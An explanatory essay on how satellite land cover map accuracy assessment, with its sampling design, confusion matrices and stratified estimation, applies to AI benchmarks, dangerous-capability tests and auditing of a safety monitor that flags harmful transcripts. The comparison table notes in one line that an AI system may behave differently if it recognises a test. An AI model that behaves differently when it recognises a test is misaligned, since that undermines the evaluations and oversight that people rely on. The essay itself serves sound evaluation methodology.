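# What satellite map accuracy assessment can teach AI capability and safety evaluation

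## How is a satellite map's accuracy assessed, and what is the counterpart in AI testing?

A land cover map divides the Earth's surface into classes such as forest, cropland, water and built-up land. Most such maps are now made by computer programs that assign a class to each spot on the ground using satellite images. Countries use them to back claims about forest carbon, and relief agencies use similar maps to judge how much damage a disaster has done. An accuracy assessment estimates how often such a map is right. The assessor selects a sample of places, establishes as well as possible what is there, compares the findings with the map, and computes an estimate with a margin of error. The current international guidelines, *Land Cover and Change Map Accuracy Assessment and Area Estimation Good Practices* (Tyukavina, Stehman and colleagues, 2025), describe a map without such an assessment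 as no more than a prototype or an untested hypothesis.

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have a similar problem. People can ask a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, for an endless variety of things. Testers can check only a few of those requests, and somebody has to judge whether each answer was good. The resulting score is then used to describe far more answers than anyone checked. Map assessors have been refining this kind of inference for about fifty years, and much of what they know also applies to AI.

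### From image to map

A satellite image is a grid of cells called pixels. For each pixel, an optical sensor records how strongly the ground reflects light in several wavelength bands, some of them invisible to the eye. The European Sentinel-2 satellites return to the same place every five days, and their finest pixels are 10 metres across. Maps from the American Landsat satellites typically have 30-metre pixels, but the Landsat archive goes back to 1972.

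*From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* (Sialelli, Young and colleagues, 2026) describes how these measurements become a finished map. Map makers correct the measurements for atmospheric effects and mask out clouds, often merging several satellite passes into one composite image. They gather training examples, which are places whose class someone has already identified, and fit a classifier, a program that learns which patterns of measurements go with which class. Then they run the classifier on every pixel in the region and tidy the result, for instance by reclassifying a lone pixel whose neighbours all belong to another class. The WorldCereal team made its global cropland map for 2021 this way and spent most of its computing budget of about €100,000 on preparing the images.

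Errors enter at every step. In some regions cloud hides the ground in the same season every year, and since 2003 a fault in Landsat 7 has left wedge-shaped gaps across roughly 22% of each scene. A pixel on the edge of a wood covers both trees and field but gets one label. Definitions also cause errors. A forester may count a freshly felled plantation as forest because the trees will grow back, although the image shows bare ground. Sialelli and colleagues also warn about differences between the images used for training and those used for the full run. Even a change of data provider or cloud filter can lead to "silent failure, with a plausible-looking map".

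Looking at a map tells you little about its accuracy. *Key Issues in Rigorous Accuracy Assessment of Land Cover Products* (Stehman and Foody, 2019) points out that standard software makes it very easy to produce a land cover map, and that a different classifier or training set can produce a very different map of the same region. Existing global maps typically classify much of the same land differently.

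### Fifty years of checking

Textbooks date accuracy assessment in remote sensing to about 1975, though Stehman and Foody found that crop researchers had published tables of classification errors as early as 1970. The early studies were small. In one from 1975, people with no experience of airborne radar images had to name the land cover of 32 objects in Melbourne, Florida, and the author reported the share they got right. In 1998 Stehman and Czaplewski divided the work into the three parts that assessors still use: sampling design, response design and analysis. The Committee on Earth Observation Satellites (CEOS), through which space agencies coordinate their work, published its first protocol for validating global land cover maps in 2006. *Good Practices for Estimating Area and Assessing Accuracy of Land Change* (Olofsson, Foody and colleagues, 2013), a preprint of a 2014 journal article,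 extended the advice to maps of change and to estimating area. CEOS endorsed the successor to its 2006 protocol, the guidelines by Tyukavina and colleagues, on 17 November 2025.

### The three parts, with an example

Suppose a map covers 900 square kilometres with one million pixels, each 30 metres by 30 metres. It labels 200,000 of them "forest" and the rest "other land". The numbers are invented, but the procedure is standard.

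The sampling design determines which pixels the assessor will check. Here the assessor draws 500 of the map's million pixels at random, each with the same chance of selection. This is the simplest form of probability sample, and the random draw justifies a conclusion about the whole map from so few pixels. The precision of that conclusion depends on the number of pixels checked. Stehman (2020), in *Ground Verification and Accuracy Assessment*, calls it a common misunderstanding that precision depends on the percentage of the map sampled.

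The response design is the set of rules for deciding what is at each sampled place and whether the map agrees. Each place gets a reference label, which is the best practical determination of its true class. The label may come from a field visit, but more often a trained photo-interpreter assigns it by studying sharper images than those used to make the map. Interpreters should not know the map's label for the place they are studying, and their labels must be more accurate than the map's. For a map of 1990, the old satellite images may be all that survives, so interpreters have to gain the extra accuracy by examining each place more carefully. This is feasible because an expert can spend several minutes on each of 500 sampled pixels, though not on each of a million.

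Interpreters also need a rule for borderline cases before they start labelling. For example, the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization defines forest as having a minimum area of half a hectare, or about six of these pixels, so an interpreter who follows that definition cannot label a pixel without looking at its neighbours. Interpreters still make mistakes, and those mistakes affect the accuracy figures.

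The analysis turns the 500 comparisons into estimates. It starts from a confusion matrix, which crosses the map's label with the reference label:

| | Reference: forest | Reference: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Map: forest** | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| **Map: other** | 30 | 370 | 400 |
| **Total** | 120 | 380 | 500 |

The diagonal cells hold the agreements. Overall accuracy is their share of the total, (90 + 370) / 500, or 92%.

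User's accuracy is calculated from a row of the error matrix. Of the 100 sampled pixels that the map labels forest, 90 are forest, so the user's accuracy for forest is 90%. Someone who visits a place mapped as forest will find forest there nine times in ten. The remaining 10% is the commission error. Producer's accuracy is calculated from a column. The sample contains 120 pixels of real forest, and the map labels 90 of them forest, so the producer's accuracy is 75%. The remaining 25%, which is forest the map missed, is the omission error.

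In machine learning, user's accuracy is known as precision, and producer's accuracy as recall or sensitivity. Specificity is the producer's accuracy of the background class, here 370 / 380, or 97%. Machine-learning papers often combine precision and recall into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is 0.82 for this map. Tyukavina and colleagues accept the F1 score only alongside the two separate figures, because it treats both kinds of error as equally important and users seldom do. For example, a forest agency that sends officers out to stop illegal clearing will want high user's accuracy, even if some clearings go unmapped, because false alarms lead to wasted journeys.

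Each figure needs a margin of error. For a proportion p from n randomly drawn cases, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Overall accuracy therefore has a standard error of √(0.92 × 0.08 / 500), or 1.2 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval of about 2.4 points either way. The forest figures have wider intervals, roughly 6 points either way for user's accuracy and 8 for producer's accuracy, because they are based on only 100 and 120 pixels.

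The same table can be used to correct the map's estimate of area. Forest makes up 20% of the map's pixels, which gives an area of 180 square kilometres. It makes up 120 of the 500 reference labels, or 24%, which gives 216 square kilometres. The pixel count is too low because the map omits more forest than it wrongly adds. Olofsson and colleagues therefore recommend estimating area from the reference labels.

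The principle is the same with more classes. Stehman gives an example with three, in which the cells hold percentages of the region's area. Artificial surfaces cover 8% of the region on the map and 10% in reality, and the mapped and actual areas overlap on 6%. Their user's accuracy is therefore 75% (6/8) and their producer's accuracy 60% (6/10), while the map's overall accuracy is 77%.

### Benchmarks, judges and tests for danger

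A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The tasks may be multiple-choice questions, mathematics problems with one correct number, or programming tasks that another program checks. Testers usually report the share of tasks a model gets right. In mapping terms, the answer key is the reference data and the score is the overall accuracy. Testers could draw the tasks at random from a larger collection, but *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that they often score a curated subset instead.

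Many benchmarks have no confusion matrix, because the matrix needs a few labels that recur from case to case, and each problem in a set of mathematics problems has its own answer. A confusion matrix can be used when an AI system sorts things into classes. Suppose a safety filter reads 500 requests to a chatbot and flags the harmful ones, with the same numbers as the forest map. It flags 100 requests, of which 90 are harmful, but 120 of the 500 were harmful, so it misses 30. The filter is 92% accurate overall, yet it misses a quarter of the harmful requests.

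For a summary or a piece of advice, there may be no answer key. People can grade such answers, but this is slow and expensive, and testers increasingly use an LLM judge, a large language model (LLM) that grades another model's output. The judge typically receives the task, the answer and some marking instructions, and returns a score or picks the better of two answers. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026), which sorts language model failures into types, asked a judge model which label better fitted each error in a sample, and the judge agreed with the assigned labels 92% of the time on average. A map assessor would call this a consistency check. Sialelli and colleagues classify comparisons between maps the same way, since both maps may be wrong. The judge's agreement is evidence of accuracy only if someone has shown that the judge is more accurate than the labels it is checking.

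A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system could help cause severe harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. A tester might put the system into an isolated computer network with known weaknesses and record whether it breaks in, or ask it for help with a laboratory procedure and have a biologist grade the advice. Testers want to know how much the system could do for a determined user, so they use better prompts, extra tools, more computation or further training to bring out its best performance, a process called elicitation. Map assessment has no such step, because an assessor's effort does not improve a finished map. Testers also have to observe a stand-in for the severe harm, which does not occur in the test itself.

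### How far the counterparts match

| Map assessment | AI evaluation | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Task, such as one question or one programming job | **Loose.** A map comes with a complete list of its pixels; most kinds of task have no complete list. |
| Map label | The model's answer | **Loose.** The label stays the same; the answer can vary with the prompt and from run to run. |
| Reference label | Answer key, human label or verified outcome | Close where an answer is checkable, **loose** where quality is a matter of judgement. |
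| Photo-interpreter | Grader, either a person or an LLM judge | **Loose.** The interpreter works without seeing the map's label; the grader has to read the answer. |
| Confusion matrix | The same matrix, for a filter or a judge | Close, but many benchmarks have none. |
| Map version | Model version | **Loose.** Each needs a fresh assessment, but a new model may have met the old test questions in training. |
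| Map under assessment | AI system under test | **Loose.** A map cannot react to a check; an AI system may behave differently if it recognises a test. |

Photo-interpreters label sites without seeing the map's labels, because people tend to agree with a label that is already there. A grader marking an essay or a piece of advice can't be protected in the same way, because the grader has to read the answer to mark it. Testers can hide which model wrote the answer, which guards against favouritism but doesn't make a fluent wrong answer less persuasive. An answer key comes closer to blind labelling if its writer hadn't seen any model's output.

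The match between mapping and AI testing is also imperfect, because map makers do two kinds of checking, which Sialelli and colleagues complain that people confuse. In model evaluation, the makers set aside some labelled examples and test the classifier on them. In map validation, an assessor checks the finished map against independent reference data, ideally from a probability sample of the whole mapped area. WorldCereal's cropland layer was validated at 50,000 randomly drawn sites. The makers of ECHOSAT, a map of tree height, evaluated it against their own test set. A good result on such a test set does not guarantee a good map, because the set is seldom a random sample of the map and may leave out whole types of landscape.

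Most AI benchmarks are model evaluation under this division, because their scores measure how a model performs on a set of test cases that somebody assembled.

Researchers seem to disagree about spatial cross-validation, which means training a model in some areas and testing it in others. One group called it essential, and another wrote that nobody should use it to assess map accuracy. Rolf (2023), in *Evaluation Challenges for Geospatial ML*, argues that both can be right. The method helps show how a model will perform in regions it was not trained on, but estimating the accuracy of a particular map requires a sample from the places that map covers.

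Rolf's paper is about machine learning for maps. No published work seems to extend the comparison at length to tests of AI capability or safety, so the comparison here draws on both literatures. Rolf's distinction still applies, but a language model, unlike a map, has no predefined scope, so a tester who wants the equivalent of a map's accuracy needs to define the set of tasks that the score describes.

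## What set of tasks does a benchmark score describe?

If a model solves 70% of a set of programming tasks, whether that figure holds for other tasks depends on how the ones in the set were chosen. Survey statisticians have precise terms for this problem, which map assessors also use.

### Population, frame and inclusion probability

The population is the complete set of cases that an estimate should describe. In the earlier forest map example, it is the map's million pixels. The sampling frame is the list or area from which the assessor draws the sample. Tyukavina and colleagues distinguish list frames from area frames. A list frame names every unit, which works for pixels because a map has a finite number of them. An area frame gives only the boundary of the region, and the assessor draws random coordinates inside it. Assessors who sample points need an area frame because a region contains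 infinitely many points, which can't all be listed.

In a probability sample, a random procedure selects the units, every unit in the population has a chance above zero of being selected, and the assessor knows that chance, called the inclusion probability, for each selected unit. When an assessor draws 500 of a million pixels with equal chances, each pixel's inclusion probability is 1 in 2,000. The inverse of this probability is the pixel's weight, so each sampled pixel represents 2,000 pixels of the map. Inclusion probabilities may differ between pixels, as long as the assessor weights the results to match.

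### Why a bigger roadside sample does not help

Fieldwork is cheapest next to a road. Suppose the forest map is 92% accurate overall, with 98% accuracy on the 400,000 pixels within a kilometre of a road and 88% on the 600,000 pixels farther away. A field team checks 500 random pixels from the roadside strip and estimates the map's accuracy at about 98%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.2 points either way. If the team checks 50,000 roadside pixels instead, the interval shrinks to about 0.1 points, but the estimate stays at 98%. Both estimates are sound for the roadside strip, but they are six points too high for the whole map, and checking more roadside pixels doesn't reduce that error.

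Weighting can't correct this, because a pixel's weight is the inverse of its inclusion probability, and pixels far from any road had a probability of zero. Tyukavina and colleagues say such a team can either restrict the population to places that could have entered the sample, which they call less satisfactory, or rely on a statistical model to draw conclusions about the rest.

Zaytar, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *Crop Mapping Evaluation under Sampling Bias*, measured how large the error can get. They simulated six habits of field teams, such as keeping to roads or skipping small parcels, in five European regions where farmers declare the crop on each parcel to claim subsidies. These declarations provide true labels for the declared cropland. For each habit, they drew 1,000 labels, trained and tested classifiers on them in the usual way, and compared the test macro-F1 (the average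 of the F1 scores of two classes) with the classifiers' macro-F1 across the whole region.

Labels drawn evenly gave almost no error in the score. Favouring large parcels inflated it by up to 0.20. Sampling along roads changed it by 0.02 or less in every region, presumably because the classifiers did about as well far from roads as near them. The team had picked regions where it expected large errors in the score, so 0.20 is towards the upper end of the likely range. A lopsided sample gives a wrong overall score only if performance differs between the cases it covers and the cases it leaves out, which the sample alone can't show.

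### Two ways to justify a conclusion

With a probability sample, an assessor can use design-based inference, which gets its validity from the random draw. The margin of error describes how much the estimate would vary across all the samples the same procedure could have produced. The assessor needs no theory about where the map goes wrong, because the estimate remains unbiased even if errors cluster in one valley or along every forest edge. For this reason, Tyukavina and colleagues see no need to space sampled pixels apart, and they warn that discarding pixels for being too close together can make the inclusion probabilities impossible to work out. The assessor must still carry out the draw as planned and use formulas that fit it. If a team can't reach some of the selected sites, the case for the estimate's validity is weaker, and under the guidelines, the team should fully account for the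 missing sites.

Model-based inference doesn't require a random sample. The assessor assumes that a statistical model generated the observations, fits the model to the available data, and uses it to predict the cases nobody checked. For the roadside team, the model might be that accuracy falls steadily with distance from the road. The team could estimate the slope within the first kilometre and extend the line to the most remote hills. The answer is valid if the relationship holds there, which data from the first kilometre can't establish. Model-based inference is legitimate, and it is the only method available for a convenience sample. Map assessors have made limited use of it so far.

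Zaytar and colleagues tried a correction of this general kind. They trained a program to tell labelled places from places drawn evenly across the region, then gave more weight to labels from conditions the field teams had under-sampled. The weights remove the bias only if the classifier makes the same errors in labelled and unlabelled places that look alike to the program. In Europe, where the researchers could check, the largest average error fell from 0.18 under spatial cross-validation to 0.07. Their 95% intervals contained the true value in 89% of runs.

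They then applied the method to a Kenyan dataset that a field team had collected with helmet-mounted cameras while travelling along roads. Every "non-crop" label in it lay on a road, although trees cover 44% of the region. The estimated score fell from 0.93 to 0.61, with an interval from 0.34 to 0.82. Most of the 2,478 labels received almost no weight, so the estimate was about as precise as one from 20 labels. The new estimate is much less misleading than 0.93, but a small random sample of the region would have been more informative than the whole collection.

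### How benchmark makers choose their tasks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how researchers build benchmarks for language models. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conference series to 2,189, and a language model screened these down to 522. A team of 29 experts then read the remaining papers and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, a reviewer answered a fixed list of questions, including how the benchmark's creators had selected their test items.

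| How the makers chose items | Used at least in part | Used exclusively |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted: define a space of tasks and pick items from it deliberately | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| Criterion: filter a larger set by stated rules | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Convenience: take data that are readily available | 39.3% | 12.3% |
| Random: define a space of tasks and draw items from it by chance | 17.1% | 7.0% |

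So only about 31 of the 445 benchmarks relied on random selection alone. The figures are approximate. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement across all questions was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance). The 39.3% figure adds the 12.3% that used only convenience sampling to the 27.0% that used it in part, but a later passage of the paper gives the total as 27.0%.

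Bean and colleagues treat the items in any benchmark as a sample from a much larger set of possible items, and they recommend random sampling or stratified sampling (drawing separately from defined groups). They argue that a small, well-designed set can support a claim better than a large one, and at lower cost. One of their examples is a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a score on those questions is a poor guide to performance on problems with more difficult numbers.

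Even a random sample can represent only the source it was drawn from. For example, one benchmark that the reviewers counted as random tests how well models turn informal text into academic prose, using text sampled from Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers. At best, its score describes performance on the informal text found in that database. People who ask a chatbot for help with a first draft may write quite differently.

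### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), in which Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues distinguish two things that a score can mean. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions. Generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential questions similar to those. In mapping, the counterpart of benchmark accuracy would be the map's accuracy on the 500 pixels that the assessor happened to check, which matters only as a way to estimate the accuracy of the whole map.

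The two quantities can have the same estimate but very different margins of error. Suppose a model answers each of a benchmark's 200 questions ten times, getting 140 right every time and 60 wrong every time. Its benchmark accuracy is 70%, with no visible uncertainty, since another run would presumably give the same result. Its generalized accuracy is also estimated at about 70%, but this estimate is less certain because another 200 questions from the same source might have been easier or harder. The standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or 3.2 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about 6 points either way.

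NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, shows the same pattern in real data. The team tested 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the intervals for generalized accuracy were wider than those for benchmark accuracy. Two models may therefore differ clearly on the benchmark's questions but not on the wider universe of similar questions.

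To narrow the wider intervals, Keller and colleagues use generalized linear mixed models. In the simplest version, the probability p that a model answers a question correctly follows

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − d,

where a is the model's ability and d is the difficulty of the question. The method treats the difficulties as random draws from a common distribution, usually a bell curve, and estimates its spread from the results of all the models together. Averaging p over that distribution gives the generalized accuracy. With a well-specified model, the estimates come out close to the simple average, with tighter intervals.

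The method also shows how consistently models answer each question, which an average score hides. The tested models scored roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one about whether logical arguments are valid. They tended to get the same table problem consistently right or consistently wrong, while their answers to the same logic problem varied more between attempts.

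Any interval for generalized accuracy, including the simple one in the invented example, assumes that the questions represent a wider population as a random sample would. Usually nobody has drawn the questions at random, and some makers choose them because models fail them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) points out that the makers of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, filtered out candidate problems that the best language models of the time could answer. The standard error formula gives the same result whether questions were chosen this way or at random.

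This makes generalized accuracy a model-based quantity. NIST acknowledges that mixed models need additional assumptions, and says there are some ways to check those assumptions with the models. The checks can reveal a strange question or a poor fit among the questions in the benchmark, but nothing about the kinds of question that its makers never wrote. A tester who reports generalized accuracy should therefore say which universe of questions it refers to.

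### Where lists of tasks exist

Occupational statistics provide the most systematic starting point so far. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of professional work, starts with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. Within each sector, it selects the occupations with the highest total pay, as long as at least 60% of the work is digital. It estimates that share using O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. The full benchmark has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each of the 44 selected occupations, and 220 of them are public.

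The procedure follows explicit, repeatable rules down to the level of occupations. Experienced professionals supplied the tasks, basing them on their own work and matching them to O*NET's task descriptions for broad coverage. Other experts rated how representative each task was. No stage used a random draw, so a task's chance of inclusion is generally unknown. It is zero for manual labour and for any task that depends on proprietary software, personal data, extensive unwritten know-how or communication with other people, because the benchmark excludes them.

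When GDPval appeared, graders judged 47.6% of the deliverables from the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, to be as good as or better than a human expert's. This result covers 220 self-contained tasks that professionals considered typical, and it does not mean that the model could do 47.6% of the work in those occupations. Because each occupation has the same number of tasks, a small occupation also influences the average as much as a large one. Adding more occupations would not by itself change this. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) introduces 83 tasks from 36 occupations that GDPval lacks, but states that they are not a sample weighted by economic output.

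The non-profit evaluator METR built its tasks for a different purpose. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model completes half the time. Kwa and colleagues fit the curve

p(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where t is the human time for a task, h is the model's time horizon, β sets the steepness, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function. When t equals h, the probability is 50%.

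METR's original suite had 170 tasks. Of these, 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software, security and reasoning challenges, and 7 were day-long research problems from RE-Bench. METR wrote the other 66 because HCAST had almost nothing that takes a person less than a minute. The writers of these short tasks did not look at any model's performance until they had finished, a sensible precaution against picking tasks to suit a result. According to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), METR assembled the suite to be indicative of tasks that could help AI agents assist in AI research. That is close to declaring a population, but there is no list of such tasks from which METR could have drawn.

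In a January 2026 note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) acknowledged that selection bias is possible and that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within a year or two. The same month, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, and most of the new estimates fell within the earlier confidence intervals. This suggests that the estimates don't depend heavily on the particular tasks chosen. But the 73 additional tasks came from the same kind of source, so the result doesn't show whether tasks from a different source would give similar estimates.

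METR calculates its error bars by resampling groups of related tasks, then tasks, then attempts. They show how the result might vary if METR had collected other tasks in the same way, and they rest on the same assumption as NIST's generalized accuracy. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the trend, which in their data is a doubling of the time horizon about every seven months, than in the time horizon of any one model, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise the estimates for all models together. The length of the time horizon depends heavily on the kind of task. The research group Epoch AI notes that a time horizon based on chess would have led to absurd predictions in the 1990s.

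Public code repositories offer the closest equivalent to a map's list of pixels, because a typical open-source project numbers every reported fault or request, and a tester could draw from the complete list. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, takes its tasks from large projects such as Django, a toolkit for building websites. According to Kwa and colleagues, its makers kept only tasks that were well specified and that a computer could check. A score therefore describes, at most, performance on clear, checkable issues from a few prominent projects, and not on vague requests or companies' private code.

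AI testers tend to collect tasks that a program can score, much as field surveyors collect samples near roads, because these are easier to assess. The European crop study found that keeping to roads did little harm. The same could be true of automatic scoring if models did equally well on tasks that are hard to check, but the available evidence suggests they do not. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment or scarce resources. Among tasks of similar length, models did worse on the messier ones, although they improved at a similar pace on messier and less messy tasks. All of these tasks were scored automatically, so the comparison does not directly measure how models do on work that no program can grade.

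### Can tasks be sampled at all?

Many researchers would say that this approach is too demanding. A map covers a bounded area, but "mathematics" or "helping with research" has no boundary. New tasks appear all the time, there is no agreed way to count them, and a request can be reworded endlessly. On this view, the right model for AI testing is psychometrics, the science of measuring human abilities. Exam boards choose algebra questions of known difficulty, rather than drawing them at random from all algebra questions, and use the answers to estimate a student's ability. Item response theory, the standard framework for this, uses equations like the one in the NIST report. If the equation holds, a tester can predict performance on any new task of known difficulty, regardless of how the original items were chosen.

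Kearns (2025) argues for this approach in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Users care whether a system can do mathematics, he argues, not how it scores on a particular mathematics benchmark, and combining many flawed benchmarks should estimate that ability better than any one of them. But he also found that the standard psychometric models tend to give misleading results for AI. When he applied them to a large public leaderboard, the dominant "ability" they extracted appeared to be mostly a proxy for the AI model's size. His own version accounts for size separately and predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than an existing alternative did.

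The approach also needs the difficulty of tasks that no model has attempted, which human judgement predicts well only in some cases. In METR's suite, the time people needed for a task predicted the models' average success well, but on GPQA-Diamond, NIST found only a weak relationship between the question writers' difficulty labels and the difficulty for the models. Results also depend on how the analyst sets up the equations. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and that such choices matter more as models solve most of the suite. On its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* page, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

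A defender of sampling can reply that tasks can be sampled without a complete list of them. Map assessors can't list every point in a landscape, but they can sample it with a random procedure that can select any point with a known chance. A company could sample its own work in a similar way by drawing employees at random from the payroll and half-hours at random from the calendar, then recording whatever task was under way. Long tasks would come up more often than short ones, in proportion to the time they take, and the tester could weight for that, as assessors already do when random points select fields in proportion to their area.

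The tester can also declare a narrower population, such as all the issues users filed last year in 200 named repositories, or all the requests in a chatbot's log. But the declared population may not be the one that matters. A prospective buyer of an AI system wants to know about next year's tasks, and someone worried about misuse wants to know about requests nobody has made yet. No sample of existing records can cover those, so a claim about them needs a model of some kind.

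That is a good reason to use latent-ability models for the last step, but not for every step. Where records exist, as they do for software issues, customer enquiries and many kinds of office work, drawing tasks at random takes little effort and removes an assumption that nobody can check. If a tester draws 300 issues at random from a company's own tracker, the score describes that tracker, and its margin of error can be calculated without a theory of ability. Predicting whether the same AI model would do as well at another company requires a statistical model, and testing the AI model on 300 issues from that company's tracker would show whether the prediction was right.

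## How should a limited number of test cases be chosen and weighted?

A simple random sample consists mostly of common cases, which is a problem when a tester cares about rare ones. Suppose a company uses a program, called a monitor, to read transcripts of an AI system's work and flag harmful behavior. In one month the monitor reads 100,000 transcripts and flags 2,000, or 2%. The company can pay people to audit 500. If it draws those 500 at random from the whole month, only about 10 will be flagged ones, too few to show how often a flag is right.

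Map assessors run into the same difficulty with deforestation, which may affect only 2% of a region during the years a map covers. They usually use stratified random sampling, dividing the population into non-overlapping groups, called strata, and drawing a separate random sample from each. Tyukavina and colleagues recommend it as the general-purpose design because it does best overall on criteria such as cost, precision and ease of changing the sample size midway.

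### Counting each stratum at its true size

The company treats flagged and unflagged transcripts as two strata. Its auditors read 100 randomly drawn flagged transcripts and find that 80 are harmful. They also read 400 randomly drawn unflagged transcripts and find 4 harmful ones. (The numbers are invented.)

The auditors read 1 in 20 of the flagged transcripts but only 1 in 245 of the unflagged ones, so each harmful transcript found among the unflagged ones has to count for far more than one found among the flagged. Without that weighting, the monitor seems to catch 80 of 84 harmful transcripts, or 95%.

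| | In the month | Audited | Found harmful | Weight | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 2,000 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 1,600 |
| **Unflagged** | 98,000 | 400 | 4 | 245 | 980 |
| **Total** | 100,000 | 500 | 84 | | 2,580 |

About 2.6% of the month's transcripts were harmful, and the monitor caught 1,600 of an estimated 2,580, or 62%.

Statisticians usually write this with shares instead of counts. If stratum h holds a share W_h of the population, and a share p_h of its sampled cases are harmful, the estimated overall rate is

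p = Σ W_h p_h = 0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 2.58%.

The samples from different strata are independent, so their variances add, each multiplied by the square of the stratum's share:

variance = Σ W_h² p_h(1 − p_h) / n_h,

where n_h is the number of cases checked in the stratum. (Some textbooks divide by n_h − 1, which hardly matters at these sizes.) Here the standard error is 0.49 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about 1 point either way. A simple random sample of 500 would have a margin of about 1.4 points, and the company would have to audit roughly 1,030 transcripts that way to match the stratified result.

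The catch rate is much less certain, with a 95% interval from about 39% to 85%. It is a ratio of two estimates and depends heavily on the four harmful transcripts found in the unflagged sample. If the auditors had found two, the estimate would have been 77%, and if they had found seven, it would have been 48%.

The same sum gives an area when the transcripts are pixels and the monitor is a map of forest loss. Suppose the map shows loss on 2% of a region of 10,000 square kilometres, or 200 square kilometres. Interpreters find real loss at 80 of 100 sampled points inside the mapped loss and at 4 of 400 points outside it. The estimated loss is then 258 square kilometres, plus or minus 97. The correction can also lower the mapped figure. In AREA2's *Stratified estimation of area and accuracy*, a software tutorial with made-up sample data for Cambodia, the map shows forest loss on 6.7% of the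 country, but the estimate from the weighted sample is 5.2%, plus or minus 1.2 percentage points.

### How many cases, and in which strata

Turning the standard error formula round gives the number of cases that a simple random sample needs:

n = z² p(1 − p) / d².

Here p is the proportion the assessor expects to find, d is the desired margin of error, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. In an example from Tyukavina and colleagues, an assessor who expects 90% overall accuracy and wants a margin of 2 percentage points needs 864 cases. A margin of 1 point would take four times as many. Since p is a guess, the calculated sample size is only a guideline.

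Measuring rare classes this way takes a large sample. Deforestation figures are commonly required to have a standard error of no more than a tenth of the quantity being estimated. Meeting that requirement takes 100 random points for forest that covers half a region, but 3,233 for forest loss that covers 3%. The company would need almost 3,800 randomly drawn transcripts to estimate its 2.6% harmful rate that precisely.

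With strata, the assessor also has to divide the sample between them. Equal allocation gives each stratum the same number of cases, and proportional allocation follows the strata's sizes. Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, makes each n_h proportional to

W_h √(p_h(1 − p_h)),

which puts more cases into strata that are large or whose cases are mixed. For a fixed total, this gives the smallest possible standard error for the overall rate. In the monitor example the product is 0.008 for the flagged stratum and 0.0975 for the unflagged one, so 38 of the 500 audits go to flagged transcripts and 462 to unflagged ones.

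| How the 500 audits are divided | Flagged | Unflagged | Margin for the harmful rate | Margin for user's accuracy | Margin for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 250 | 250 | 1.2 points | 5 points | 29 points |
| As in the example | 100 | 400 | 1.0 | 8 | 23 |
| Neyman | 38 | 462 | 0.9 | 13 | 22 |
| Proportional | 10 | 490 | 1.0 | 25 | 22 |

User's accuracy is the share of flags that are correct, so it depends only on the flagged sample. An engineer who wants to cut false alarms should therefore prefer equal allocation, and a manager who wants to know how much harm is happening should prefer Neyman allocation. For maps of change, Stehman (2012), in *Impact of sample size allocation when using stratified random sampling*, likewise favored Neyman allocation for estimating area and overall accuracy, and equal allocation for user's accuracy. For assessors who mainly want user's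 accuracy, Tyukavina and colleagues suggest 75 to 150 cases in each class and regard 50 as a reasonable minimum.

Dividing the 500 audits differently does little to narrow the margin for the catch rate, but better strata can do more. Forest loss that a map misses tends to lie along the edges of the loss it shows, so map assessors often make a narrow buffer around the mapped loss its own stratum. If a monitor gives each transcript a score, the transcripts just below the flagging threshold can form a similar stratum. Suppose 8% of transcripts fall in this stratum and a tenth of them are harmful, while only 0.2% of the 90% that score lower are harmful. The overall harmful rate is still 2.58%. With three strata and Neyman allocation, the same 500 audits reduce the margin for the harmful rate from 0.9 points to about 0.6, and the margin for the catch rate from 22 points to about 15. If the missed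 cases are not near the threshold, the company loses the extra precision, but the estimate stays unbiased.

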